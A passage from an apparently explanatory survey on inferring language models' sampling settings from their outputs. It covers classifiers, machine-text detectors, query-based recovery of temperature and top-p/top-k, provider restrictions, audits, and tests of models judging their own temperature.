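| Temperature 0.7 | 39 | 4.1 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 37 | 3.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70 | 11 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 70 | 10 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121 | 38 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 685 | 612 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,081 | 7,049 |
| Human writers | 95 | 14 |

A classifier should easily separate temperature 0.5 from 1.2 in texts like these. But temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.7 look almost the same on both measures, and so do the other two pairs. The numbers match by a coincidence of scale, but the ambiguity is real because both settings make text more predictable, and a measure of predictability cannot distinguish between them. A classifier that used individual words might do better. Truncation cannot explain the results above temperature 1, although a repetition penalty also inflates MTLD, to 5,571 at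 the strongest value in the study.

These figures are averages over many texts, and a single text may be far from the average for its setting. They also come from a base model. A chat model's text probably varies less with the settings, because the model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from at each step.

A second experiment in the same study supports the same groupings. Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained text classifier, to distinguish human text from machine text generated with one setting, then tested it on other settings. After training on temperatures below 1, it was right 94% of the time on top-p text but only 63% of the time on temperatures above 1. After training on temperatures above 1, it was right 52% of the time on temperatures below 1, about as good as guessing. After training on repetition-penalty text, it was right 98% of the time on high temperatures.

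Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on each one, but accuracy fell to 72% on average when the human news articles in the test came from a different source. The classifier had partly learned features specific to the human texts in its training set, and a classifier of decoding settings could just as easily learn the quirks of its own training set.

### Detectors of machine text as temperature tests

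Many detectors of machine-written text need no labelled examples. They run the text through a language model and look for statistical signs that a machine wrote it. Several of them in effect test whether the text was sampled at a temperature below 1, although they were not designed for that purpose.

Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector, compares each token's log-probability with the expected log-probability at that step under the model. The maximum-likelihood estimate of temperature is the value at which this gap between observed and expected values is zero, whereas Fast-DetectGPT measures the gap at temperature 1. A high score means that the text is more predictable than text sampled at temperature 1 would be. Mikhaylovskiy found that human writing has an estimated temperature close to 1 under a good base model. Services often sample below 1 or truncate, so the detector can identify machine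 text by its lower temperature.

Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025), in *TempTest*, make the comparison explicit. Their score for a text $w$ of $N$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\log \epsilon_T(w) - \left(\frac{1}{T}-1\right)\log P(w)\right]$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of the text at temperature 1. The term $\epsilon_T(w)$ is a product with one factor per step, and each factor is the sum, over all tokens, of the token's probability at that step raised to the power $1/T$. The score is negative exactly when the text is more probable at temperature $T$ than at temperature 1.

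The term $\epsilon_T(w)$ represents what Kempton and colleagues call local normalization distortion, which arises because the sampler rescales probabilities at each step instead of over whole texts. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.1 at temperature 1. The first comes from a context with ten equally likely words, and the second has only one alternative, with a probability of 0.9. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. The first word stays at 0.1, because all ten words remain equally likely, but the second falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. Text sampled at a low temperature therefore still contains improbable words, but mostly where the model had many options. This pattern can't be detected from overall likelihood, because both words contribute equally to it.

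Truncation causes its own version of the distortion, which, according to *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026), depends on the product of the probabilities that the rule keeps at each step. The trace is not always usable; Kempton and colleagues describe the top-p signal as very small.

The *TempTest* score was tested on passages of only 50 tokens, sampled at temperature 0.8 from five open models. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. With the generating model's own probabilities, *TempTest* averaged 0.945, against 0.936 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.813 for plain likelihood. When other models scored text from Llama 3.1, the average fell to 0.815. The value of $T$ in the formula made little difference as long as it was not close to 1, even when it was well off the true 0.8. This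 makes detection easier, but it also means that a good detection score is weak evidence of the exact temperature.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text using Temperature Sensitivity*, compare the probability of a text at temperatures 0.7 and 1.4 and standardise the difference. On RAID, a benchmark with text from 11 models in eight domains, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.856, against 0.807 for Binoculars, a strong earlier method. They also trained a classifier on temperature-sensitivity features, which reached 0.928, but the labels were again human and machine rather than decoding settings.

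High temperatures mislead these detectors, as expected if they respond to low ones. Dubois and colleagues found that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.945 on text sampled at temperature 0.9 and 0.020 at 1.1. A repetition penalty of only 1.05 lowered it to 0.071. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the detector still separated human and machine text almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, because the machine text was now more surprising than the human text. Adding a second threshold to flag texts that are too surprising would correct this. Under the same penalty, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.444, which means that it had difficulty telling human and machine text apart.

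*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) cites earlier work in which knowing the decoding method made machine text easier to detect.

Anyone training a classifier of decoding settings on existing collections of text should first check the labels. Kempton and colleagues warn that Hugging Face's generation software applied top-k with *k* = 50 unless the user switched it off. At least three papers on detection reported results for supposedly untruncated text that had been truncated. A classifier trained on such text would learn to label truncated text as untruncated.

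### A standard for a model's verbal guess

A trained classifier is a useful baseline for a language model's stated guesses about decoding settings, because both can work from the text alone, without logits or new samples from the system. If a classifier picks the right temperature from three options 70% of the time, the texts contain enough information for at least 70% accuracy, and a model that scores 33% (chance) on the same texts has failed to use it. If both score at chance, the texts may contain too little information, so the model's failure is weak evidence about its abilities.

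Comparing a classifier with the language model itself is fair only if both are tested on the same texts with the same answer options, and if the classifier was not trained on the test prompts. Even then, the classifier has the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, whereas the model may never have been trained on its own text labelled with the temperature. The model might detect that a passage is unusually erratic but be unable to match it to a temperature. Putting a few labelled examples in the model's prompt would show how much of the gap comes from this.

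Beating the classifier does not show that a model draws on anything beyond the text. Chat models have learned far more about language than a small network trained on one collection, and that alone could explain a better score. A stricter comparison is with a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on labelled texts and given only the text. The Grover results cannot replace either comparison, because they come from a 2020 experiment on top-p that used 500 tokens of news, and so give little indication of how well anyone could judge the temperature of one sentence from a current assistant.

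## Recovering the settings of a system by querying it repeatedly

Someone who can query a system repeatedly can learn more about its decoding settings than they could from a single text, because they can estimate the output distribution from many replies to the same prompt. With 10,000 replies, the share that begin with a given token estimates that token's probability with a typical error of half a percentage point or less. Truncation is also easier to detect, because the tokens it excludes never appear in any number of replies.

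Two papers from 2023 turned this idea into working methods. Naseh and colleagues assumed that the person sending the prompts also knows some of the model's probabilities. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, used only the replies where possible. Both papers treat the person sending the prompts as an attacker, because a company may have spent money to find the settings being recovered. Naseh and colleagues estimate that paying crowd workers to compare nine configurations could cost $63,000.

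### Greedy decoding, beam search or sampling

The method of Naseh and colleagues has six stages. In the first, the attacker sends one prompt several times and checks whether the replies differ. Greedy decoding gives the same reply every time, and so does beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. A sampler is unlikely to repeat itself every time by chance. Even if every token in a 50-token reply had a probability of 0.99, twenty replies would all match only about 4 times in 100,000. A more realistic source of error, which Ippolito and colleagues point out, is that the service may store a reply and return it when the same prompt arrives again.

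To tell greedy decoding from beam search, the attacker requests a reply of one token, then two, then three. Greedy decoding never revises a token, so each longer reply begins with the shorter one. Beam search may change an early token when another continuation is more probable overall. In one example, beam search continued "Students opened their" with "doors to the public", but when allowed one more token, it switched to "doors for the first time".

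These switches also reveal the beam size, the number of partial texts that the search keeps. A search with a beam size of 5 keeps only the five most likely first tokens, so if the output starts with the seventh most likely token, the beam size must be larger than 5. The estimate is the largest rank number seen for any first token. Naseh and colleagues simulated 1,000 services and told the two methods apart every time. They report that 40 prompts were enough to estimate beam sizes between 2 and 10 accurately, though they give no error rate.

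### Temperature from a ratio of counts

If the replies vary, the attacker estimates the temperature next. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ in the model distribution and $p'_i$ its probability in the output distribution. Both come from the softmax formula, whose denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp(u_i - u_j), \qquad \frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \exp\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{T}\right)$$

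Taking logarithms of both and dividing the first by the second removes the logits:

$$T = \frac{\ln(p_i/p_j)}{\ln(p'_i/p'_j)}$$

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 at temperature 1, and 640 replies begin with the first token and 160 with the second. The ratio of the probabilities is 2 and the ratio of the counts is 4, so the estimated temperature is $\ln 2/\ln 4$, or 0.5.

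Truncation doesn't affect this result as long as it removes neither token. After truncating, the sampler multiplies the probabilities of all the remaining tokens by the same factor, which cancels in $p'_i/p'_j$. It cancels whether the software truncates before or after it applies the temperature, so the attacker doesn't need to know the order. However, the formula fails if a repetition penalty affects only one of the two tokens.

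The precision depends on the counts and the prompt. With 640 and 160 replies, the standard error is about 0.03, and ten times as many replies would reduce it to 0.01. As with a single text, tokens with nearly equal or very unequal probabilities provide little information.

Naseh and colleagues found that 1,000 queries were too few for an acceptable estimate and that 10,000 could be enough. They tested GPT-2 with nine combinations of temperature and top-k, top-p or both, and their average temperature estimate was within about 0.01 of the true value each time. With GPT-3, they estimated temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 as 0.596, 0.701 and 0.795.

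### Counting tokens to find k

Top-k allows the same number of tokens after every prompt. The attacker therefore samples the next token many times for each of several prompts and counts the distinct tokens for each prompt. If the counts are all equal, the attacker takes that number as the estimate of *k*, because a sampler without top-k is unlikely to produce the same count on several unrelated prompts.

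The method works only if the rarest permitted token turns up, which takes more queries as *k* grows. It also takes more at low temperatures, which make rare tokens rarer still. Naseh and colleagues used these numbers of queries, which may be somewhat higher than necessary:

| True *k* | Queries, top-k alone | Queries, top-k with temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 700 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
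| 60 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

A prompt that leaves many continuations open helps because it raises the probability of the rarest permitted token. If that probability is 0.0001, the token still has a 0.7% chance of never appearing in 50,000 queries.

### Estimating p

If the counts differ between prompts, top-p is the most likely explanation. The attacker applies the estimated temperature to the model distribution and compares the result with the observed frequencies. Truncation divides the probability of each kept token by the total probability of all the kept tokens, so dividing a token's probability before truncation by its observed frequency gives that total. If the top token has a probability of 0.40 after temperature scaling but opens 50% of the replies, the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.40/0.50, or 0.8.

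This total may exceed *p*, but by less than the probability of the last token in the nucleus. In the earlier example about the keys, top-p 0.9 at temperature 1 raised the probability of "desk" from 0.553 to 0.598, which gives an estimate of 0.925. The estimate is closer when the prompt has many possible next tokens, each with a low probability. In tests on GPT-2, Naseh and colleagues recovered values of *p* between 0.70 and 0.90 to within 0.004 on average, and 5,000 queries were enough for an accurate estimate.

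The derivation implies that a ratio other than 1 means the service uses top-k or top-p. If truncation removes nothing, the total is 1 and the frequencies match the probabilities, while a ratio below 1 means that something is missing. The paper's description of this stage states that a ratio other than 1 indicates neither method is used, which appears to be a mistake. Its evaluation section applies the correct rule and takes a value other than 1 as confirmation of top-p.

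Unlike the temperature formula, this one depends on whether the software applies temperature or top-p first. If the software in the keys example applies top-p 0.9 and then temperature 1.5, "desk" has a frequency of 0.512. An attacker who assumes the opposite order divides 0.451 by 0.512 and estimates *p* as 0.88.

The last stage covers services that apply top-k and then top-p. The 40 most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability after some prompts and much less after others, so the ratio varies from prompt to prompt. To find *k*, the attacker tries successive values on two prompts and keeps the one that fits the frequencies on both. The calculation assumes that the nucleus keeps the same share of the remaining probability each time. This is only roughly true, and the estimates are less accurate. For *k* = 40 and *p* = 0.8, Naseh and colleagues obtained 35 and 0.833.

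Min-p, proposed a year later, also produces varying ratios because it keeps a different share of the probability after each prompt, so the last stage could misclassify it as top-k followed by top-p. The method picks the best match from a fixed list of decoding algorithms, which didn't include min-p.

### Accuracy, cost and a defence

To test the whole procedure, Naseh and colleagues simulated 100 services with randomly chosen combinations and settings. The method identified every combination. They ran the decoding algorithms themselves on known models and did not attack any company's product.

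In a real attack, the model's own probabilities may be harder to get, because many products add a hidden prompt to the user's text, which changes these probabilities. Naseh and colleagues suggest sending a long text, so that the hidden prompt has little influence on the next token, and computing the probabilities with a copy of the base model. They tested this with a long story about a girl with magical powers and a hidden instruction to complete such a story. The temperature estimates for GPT-2 were within 0.01 of the true values, and the estimates of *p* for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were within 0.025. This was a favourable case, because the story already implied most of the instruction. A hidden instruction to give short answers or use a different style would change the next-token probabilities more.

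The attack is cheap. Naseh and colleagues calculate that the worst case, in which the system uses both top-k and top-p, takes about 400,000 queries of five tokens each. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, that would have cost $0.80, $1, $4 or $40, depending on which of the four GPT-3 versions the attacker queried. OpenAI's interface did not offer top-k, so this case could not arise there. At the same prices, estimating temperature with 10,000 queries would have cost between 2 cents and $1.

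As a defence, the service could replace one token in ten with another likely token chosen at random. This raised the estimate for a true temperature of 0.7 to 0.79, for 0.9 to 1.07, and for a true top-p of 0.8 to 0.90. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 18.0 to 19.7 at temperature 0.7 and by less at 0.9. Naseh and colleagues tested the defence only against an attacker who ignores it. If the replacements are equally likely to be any of *m* tokens, each observed frequency is 0.9 times the original output probability plus 0.1/*m*. An attacker who suspected this could correct for the noise, using more queries to make up for it.

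### Prompts with many equally likely answers

Ippolito and colleagues reduced the number of queries by choosing better prompts. One prompt introduces a list of randomly chosen adverbs and gives 16 examples. GPT-2's vocabulary contains 504 adverbs, and ideally the model would continue the list with each of them equally often. If only 40 different adverbs ever appear, truncation is a likely explanation.

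If the answers are equally likely, finding *k* is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random cards it takes to complete a set. If $n$ is greater than $2k\ln k$, then $n$ draws reveal all *k* answers with probability at least $1 - 1/k$. That is about 300 draws for *k* = 40 and 920 for *k* = 100, far below the 1,000 and 8,000 queries in the table above. Real prompts don't make the answers equally likely. For example, when a list of random digits happened to end in 2, 4, 6, the models overwhelmingly continued with 8.

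The program therefore uses two prompts, one for nouns and one for adverbs, and sends each in batches of 100. It stops when both have produced the same number of distinct answers and the rarest answer to each has appeared at least twice, or after 3,200 replies per prompt. Ippolito and colleagues tested it on four open models, with 100 values of *k* between 1 and 500 for each. Depending on the model, it found the exact value in 0% to 44% of cases and came within 5 of it in 71% to 81%. It was most accurate when *k* was below about 300.

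They also report average errors of 0.9 to 2.3, but these can't be averages of the absolute error. With GPT-2 XL, a fifth of the estimates were off by more than 5, which alone makes the average absolute error at least 1.2, not the reported 0.9. Perhaps errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

Two prompts with very different numbers of plausible answers can distinguish top-k from top-p sampling. Ippolito and colleagues used the adverb prompt and a second prompt that ends just before the name of a month. Top-k with *k* = 10 allows ten answers to each. If all the answers were equally likely, top-p with *p* = 0.9 would allow about 454 of the 504 adverbs but only 12 of the 13 months (they counted Ramadan as a month). The two methods coincide when *k* = 1 and *p* is near 0, because both then amount to greedy decoding.

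To estimate *p*, the program counts the distinct months or dates that appear, then adds up the probabilities of that many top answers under a reference model. As with temperature, accuracy depends heavily on the reference model. With GPT-2 Base as the reference, the estimate was within 0.05 of the true value for 93% of systems that ran GPT-2 Base and 88% of those that ran Pythia 2.7B, but only 23% of those that ran GPT-3 Davinci. With Davinci as the reference, it was that close for 51% of the Davinci systems and at most 8% of the others.

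### The die with 14 faces

Ippolito and colleagues also tried the method on versions of ChatGPT from December 2022 and January 2023. They asked it for a month, a date in March, and the results of rolling a 20-sided and a 100-sided die.

| Answer requested | Replies | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 200 | 0.84 |
| Date in March | 125 | 0.74 |
| 20-sided die | 115 | 0.79 |
| 100-sided die | 500 | 0.86 |

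The mean is 0.81. OpenAI had not published the setting, so they could not check it.

The estimates of *p* are not very consistent. With the right reference distribution and enough replies, each one would exceed the true *p* by less than the probability of the rarest permitted answer. For a 100-sided die, that limit should be around one percentage point, so *p* would have to be about 0.85 or more. But the estimate from dates implies that *p* is no more than 0.74. Either 125 replies missed some permitted dates, or the reference distributions were wrong. Ippolito and colleagues took the references from five versions of GPT-3 and used whichever came closest to ChatGPT's answers.

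The reference distribution could well be wrong, because a tuned model's uneven probabilities can look like truncation. In 115 rolls of the smaller die, ChatGPT returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. A fair die would miss one or more faces only about 5% of the time, so the output distribution was clearly not uniform. But language models produce some numbers more often than others even without truncation. If ChatGPT gave each of the six missing faces a probability of 0.1%, 115 rolls would miss all six about half the time, even without truncation. A temperature below 1 would make those faces rarer, and the method does not account for temperature. The estimate of 0.81 could therefore come from a service that used no truncation.

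More replies could settle part of the question. If each of the six faces had a 0.1% probability, at least one would almost certainly appear in 3,000 rolls, whereas a forbidden face would never appear. ChatGPT's rate limits made that many trials impractical at the time. Even 3,000 rolls would not distinguish a forbidden face from one with a probability of one in a million without access to the model's probabilities.

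### What services expose now

These attacks worked on services that revealed a lot. In 2023, OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned the probabilities of the top tokens and let the caller set temperature and top-p. However, Naseh and colleagues found that when a request set both temperature and top-p, the service accepted both settings but applied only the temperature.

Several leading companies have since restricted these controls. In its migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic tells developers to set temperature or top-p but not both. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* (2026) lists the same change for that model. OpenRouter ignores any values that callers send for these settings. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes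 migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer reports that non-default values now cause an error. A caller who asks for temperature 0.2 may therefore get either an error message or a normal reply at some other temperature.

OpenAI's restrictions depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that setting a small GPT-5 model's temperature to 0.1 produced an error message saying that only the default of 1 is supported. Braintrust, which makes developer tools for language-model software, advises its customers to send a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and never to older GPT-5 models. GPT-5.4 also returns token probabilities only when reasoning effort is "none".

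Access to the temperature setting had become uneven by July 2026, when Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) queried six models for *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They requested temperature 1 wherever the service supported it. This was possible for Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open models hosted on Groq, but not for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

When a provider removes a setting from the interface, the sampler still uses it, but the provider chooses the value and outsiders have fewer ways to check it. Without token probabilities, an attacker lacks the numerator of the temperature formula. The method still applies to open models, because their weights can be used to compute those probabilities.

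Reasoning models pose a further problem, because the formula requires every draw to come from the same context. A model that reasons first may write a different hidden passage each time, so its first visible token follows a different context in each reply. Suppose the reasoning favours "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest, and the visible answer almost always matches the reasoning. The replies will split 80 to 20, but those proportions don't come from a single next-token distribution. The temperature may have influenced the split through the reasoning, but the formula can't recover the temperature from the answers.

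### Audits of commercial services

Recent audits can detect changed decoding settings when the auditor has a copy of the model. The method of Karvonen and colleagues and the rank-based uniformity test both did so in the experiments described earlier.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) tests for a different kind of misreporting, in which a provider overstates the number of tokens in its replies to charge more. After each reply, the auditor takes the number of tokens the provider reported and subtracts the average number the model would use for the same text. For an honest provider, the difference averages zero. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each reply by 1 plus a multiple of the difference. The auditor accuses the provider of misreporting if the score exceeds 20, a threshold that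 keeps the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%. In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 replies.

The paper does not test decoding settings, but the same kind of score could be used to test them. At the claimed temperature, a token's surprisal minus the entropy at that step averages zero, and at a higher temperature the average becomes positive. By combining these differences through multiplication, an auditor could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough, without fixing the number of queries in advance. Either version of the test requires next-token probabilities. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that regulators could require providers of closed models to give a trusted auditor access to these probabilities.

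Without such access, an outsider can compare a closed service only with its own earlier replies. A shift in token frequencies shows that something has changed, but a new model or a new system prompt could cause it as easily as a new temperature. For models that answer without hidden reasoning, the ratio formula can help narrow down the cause. If only the temperature changed, the logarithm of every ratio between two tokens' frequencies would be multiplied by the same factor, on every prompt. Halving the temperature would turn a ratio of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1, and a ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. A new model would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. This comparison needs no token probabilities, but it reveals only the ratio of the new temperature to the old one, not either value.

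## Asking models to judge their own temperature

Asking a model for its temperature takes a single prompt, whereas the methods described so far need token probabilities, labelled texts or thousands of queries. Comșa and Shanahan did this with Google's Gemini models and published a selection of the replies, most of them correct. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, then ran a larger test on other models and found that a model's answer depended mainly on the kind of sentence it had been prompted to write.

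### Three prompts for Gemini

Comșa and Shanahan collected the models' replies between October and December 2024. For the temperature questions they chose Gemini 1.0 Pro, because its output varied more with temperature than that of the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro. They set the low temperature to 0.5 and the high one to 1.5, but used only the words "high" and "low" in the prompts because the permitted range differs between providers.

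They first prompted the model with only "Estimate your LLM sampling temperature." At the default temperature, the model usually denied having one. In the reply they print, it said that "traditional language models" have temperature settings but that it was something else. In some other replies, it misread the question as being about body temperature.

The second prompt reminded the model that it was a language model with a sampling temperature, and asked whether the value was currently high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that a high setting produces creative and error-prone text and a low one produces predictable text. It then correctly estimated that its own temperature was "relatively low". It cited its "recent responses" as evidence, although the printed exchange contains no earlier ones. At 1.5, it again denied having a temperature, wrote ungrammatical sentences about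 "shadow parameters" and never gave an estimate.

The third prompt asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants, then a short paragraph on whether the temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finally the single word HIGH or LOW. At temperature 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", pointed to the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

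An appendix adds two replies at 0.5 and ten at 1.5. One of the low-temperature replies repeats the sentence about the largest land animals word for word, and the first 32 words of the reflection as well. The high-temperature replies are much more varied. Eight ended in HIGH and two in LOW. Six of them are enough to show the range:

| Sentence written at temperature 1.5 | Reflection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
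| Generous elephants share in serving teapot beverages. | Notes the exaggeration and the tea, which nobody had asked for | HIGH |
| Elephants amble through the African landscape with remarkable showmanship. | Cites the "somewhat unambiguous verbiage" | HIGH |
| The matriarchs of the gentle giants roam for acres. | Breaks off into three squid emojis | HIGH |
| Powerful matriarchs lead herds of exceptionally intelligent elephants across vast ancestral lands. | Dissolves into a long string of unrelated words | HIGH |
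| Elephants are massive creatures with wisdom in their 20-foot memories. | Calls the sentence "passably dull" | LOW |
| All montane african elephants prefer the grassland ecobiome. | Calls the output short and simple | LOW |

The model's reasons often don't support its verdict. Unambiguous wording is a poor argument for a high temperature, and in another reply the model praised a badly misspelled sentence as specific and objective before answering HIGH. Both wrong verdicts followed sentences with visible oddities (the 20-foot memories and the invented word "ecobiome") that the model didn't mention in its reflections. The reflection is also sampled at temperature 1.5 and is longer than the sentence. The string of unrelated words after the plain sentence about matriarchs is far better evidence of a high temperature than the sentence itself, but the model was asked to judge by the sentence.

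Comșa and Shanahan chose the ten replies to illustrate the variety and included the two errors on purpose, so eight correct out of ten is not an accuracy rate. They don't say how many replies they collected. They describe their goal as conceptual and leave measuring accuracy to others.

### A request for a crazy sentence

Song and colleagues could not repeat the test on the same models because Google no longer offered them. In late June 2025, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. They suspected that the elephant prompt only made a model assess how creative its sentence was, so they varied creativity separately from temperature.

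Their prompt was nearly the same as the third one above, except for the opening request, which was for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or a sentence with no adjective. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the video game World of Warcraft). They ran each of these nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 replies per model.

All four models nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after writing a factual one. The subject mattered less, but three of the four answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. A model that always answers HIGH to one request and LOW to the other is right at about half of the temperatures for each request, which is no better than chance.

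The models changed their answer with the style the prompt requested, so they were treating style as evidence of temperature. A reader who finds no evidence in a text should make the same default guess whatever the prompt requested. A single sentence may hold too little evidence of temperature for anyone to do better, but that does not explain why the models' answers changed.

The experiment is less informative about whether temperature affects the answers at all. If a model answers HIGH to 98% of the crazy sentences at a low temperature, that share can barely rise at a high one. A forced choice between two words could also hide a weak sensitivity to temperature. Song and colleagues don't report an accuracy figure for this study, and each combination of prompt and temperature has at most three replies.

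Their design changed the style and let the temperature vary independently. *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection* (Kind, 2025) separates the two with a thought experiment that holds the text fixed. The experimenter sets a high temperature but writes the start of the model's reply, with the sentence about the largest land animals and a reflection that argues for LOW. The model supplies only the last word. In Kind's example that word is LOW, because the high temperature has not influenced any of the text the model has read.

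### Creativity and improbability

The models wrongly judged temperature by how strange a sentence was. Temperature determines how often the sampler picks tokens that the model gave a low probability in that context. The context includes the request, so a crazy sentence may be the most likely reply when the prompt asks for one.

Suppose a model has received such a request and has written "The elephant wore a". Among three possible next words, it gives "tutu" 70%, "monocle" 25% and "collar" 5% at temperature 1. The softmax formula then gives these probabilities at other temperatures:

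| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tutu | 0.883 | 0.700 | 0.597 |
| monocle | 0.113 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| collar | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.103 |

"Tutu" is about 1.5 times as probable at temperature 0.5 as at 1.5, so it is weak evidence of a low temperature. "Collar", the duller word, is about 23 times as probable at 1.5 as at 0.5, so it is strong evidence of a high temperature. A reader who judged by creativity would draw the opposite conclusion from each word. Mikhaylovskiy's estimator avoids this mistake if it is run with the prompt included, because it compares each token with the alternatives the model had at that step.

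At temperature 0, the lowest setting in the experiment, the model always picks the most likely next word, so even a crazy sentence is as predictable as the model's output can be. It may look odd to a reader who has not seen the request, but the request was in the models' context, at the top of the same conversation.

When the prompt gives no instruction about style, strangeness is a somewhat better clue, because a high temperature does make sentences odder. This is probably why so many of the Gemini verdicts were right. Even then, incoherence is a better clue than novelty. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the common claim that temperature is "the creativity parameter" by having one model write stories from a fixed prompt. They found that temperature correlated only weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence.

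*Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, then had two other models rank the three answers to each prompt by creativity. GPT-4o put the answer from 0.8 first, alone or tied, on 293 prompts and the answer from 0.3 first on 217. Gemini 2.5 Pro split in much the same way. One judge put the answer from 1.5 last on 499 prompts, and the other did so on all 500. Both judges had instructions to penalise incoherence, which explains the last place, because 88% of the tokens sampled at 1.5 came from outside the 200 that Llama rated most likely. Three human raters, all co-authors of the paper, ranked 150 of the sets under the same rule and also put 1.5 last almost every time, with the other two close together.

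Perceived creativity is of little use for telling apart temperatures between 0.3 and 0.8, and by 1.5 a breakdown in the text is a better sign. Invented words, broken grammar and stray symbols are improbable after almost any request, and they appear in several of Gemini's high-temperature replies. A model that looked for them would not mistake unusual content, such as a tutu, for evidence of a high temperature.

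The confusion probably comes from training data, which presumably contains many versions of the rule "low temperature = precise, high temperature = creative". The University of New Mexico gives this as the usual explanation on a teaching page about temperature and calls it useful but incomplete. Gemini's list of signs followed the rule closely, and its reflections on elephants applied the rule to the sentence without accounting for the instructions in the prompt.

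A model may nevertheless compute a quantity closer to the one it needs to judge its temperature. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found an internal signal in language models that tracks how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own earlier predictions. This signal affects how spread out the next predictions are. When the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continued web text, the entropy of its predictions fell as the text grew longer at low temperatures, stayed roughly level at temperature 1, and rose at a high temperature. The sampling temperature therefore changes the model's later computation through the text, but that does not mean the model can describe the change. The paper's verbal test was about whether models could tell that someone else had written part of their reply, which they often could.

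### Noisy verdicts and identical sentences

These experiments would be difficult even for a model that looked for the right signs, partly because the sampler draws the model's answer at the same temperature as the sentence it is judging. After factual sentences, the share of HIGH answers therefore rises with the true temperature, even if the model has detected no sign of it.

After a crazy sentence, the same effect lowers the share of HIGH answers. A model that answers HIGH 99% of the time at temperature 1 does so only 91% of the time at temperature 2, so it becomes less accurate where HIGH is correct. If the share of HIGH answers rises with temperature for factual sentences but falls for crazy ones, noise in the verdict is the likely cause. Real sensitivity to temperature should raise the share for both.

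These figures also assume that the sampler picks one of the two permitted words, but at high temperatures it often picks something else. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) tested a model's coin flips only up to temperature 1.5, because above that the researchers could no longer extract the result from the text. Song and colleagues went up to 2.0 and excluded replies without a valid HIGH or LOW, but they don't say how many. If most of these came from the highest temperatures, the experiment kept only the unusually coherent replies from those settings and left out the texts whose temperature would have been easiest to recognise.

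The other difficulty is that a short factual sentence may be the same at every setting. Gemini's repeated sentence about the largest land animals is a small example, although both copies came from temperature 0.5. Suppose a factual sentence has ten tokens, and at temperature 1 the model gives its top choice a 99% probability at each step and a single alternative 1%. The sampler then picks the top choice at all ten steps 99.9% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 63% of the time at 1.5.

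The best possible reader, who knows these probabilities and that both settings are equally common, would answer LOW for that sentence and HIGH for any other, and would be right 68% of the time. If the top choice has a 99.9% probability at each step, the figure drops to 55%. A better understanding of creativity or probability would not raise these figures, because most of the texts are identical.

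Temperature is easier to infer than in this example when the model samples from its full vocabulary without truncation, because the probability that the top choice loses at 1.5 is spread over thousands of unlikely tokens. Top-p or top-k sampling excludes most of those tokens, so the text has fewer odd word choices. Neither Comșa and Shanahan nor Song and colleagues state which truncation settings they used, so it is hard to know how much evidence their models had.

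### Numeric guesses about whole stories

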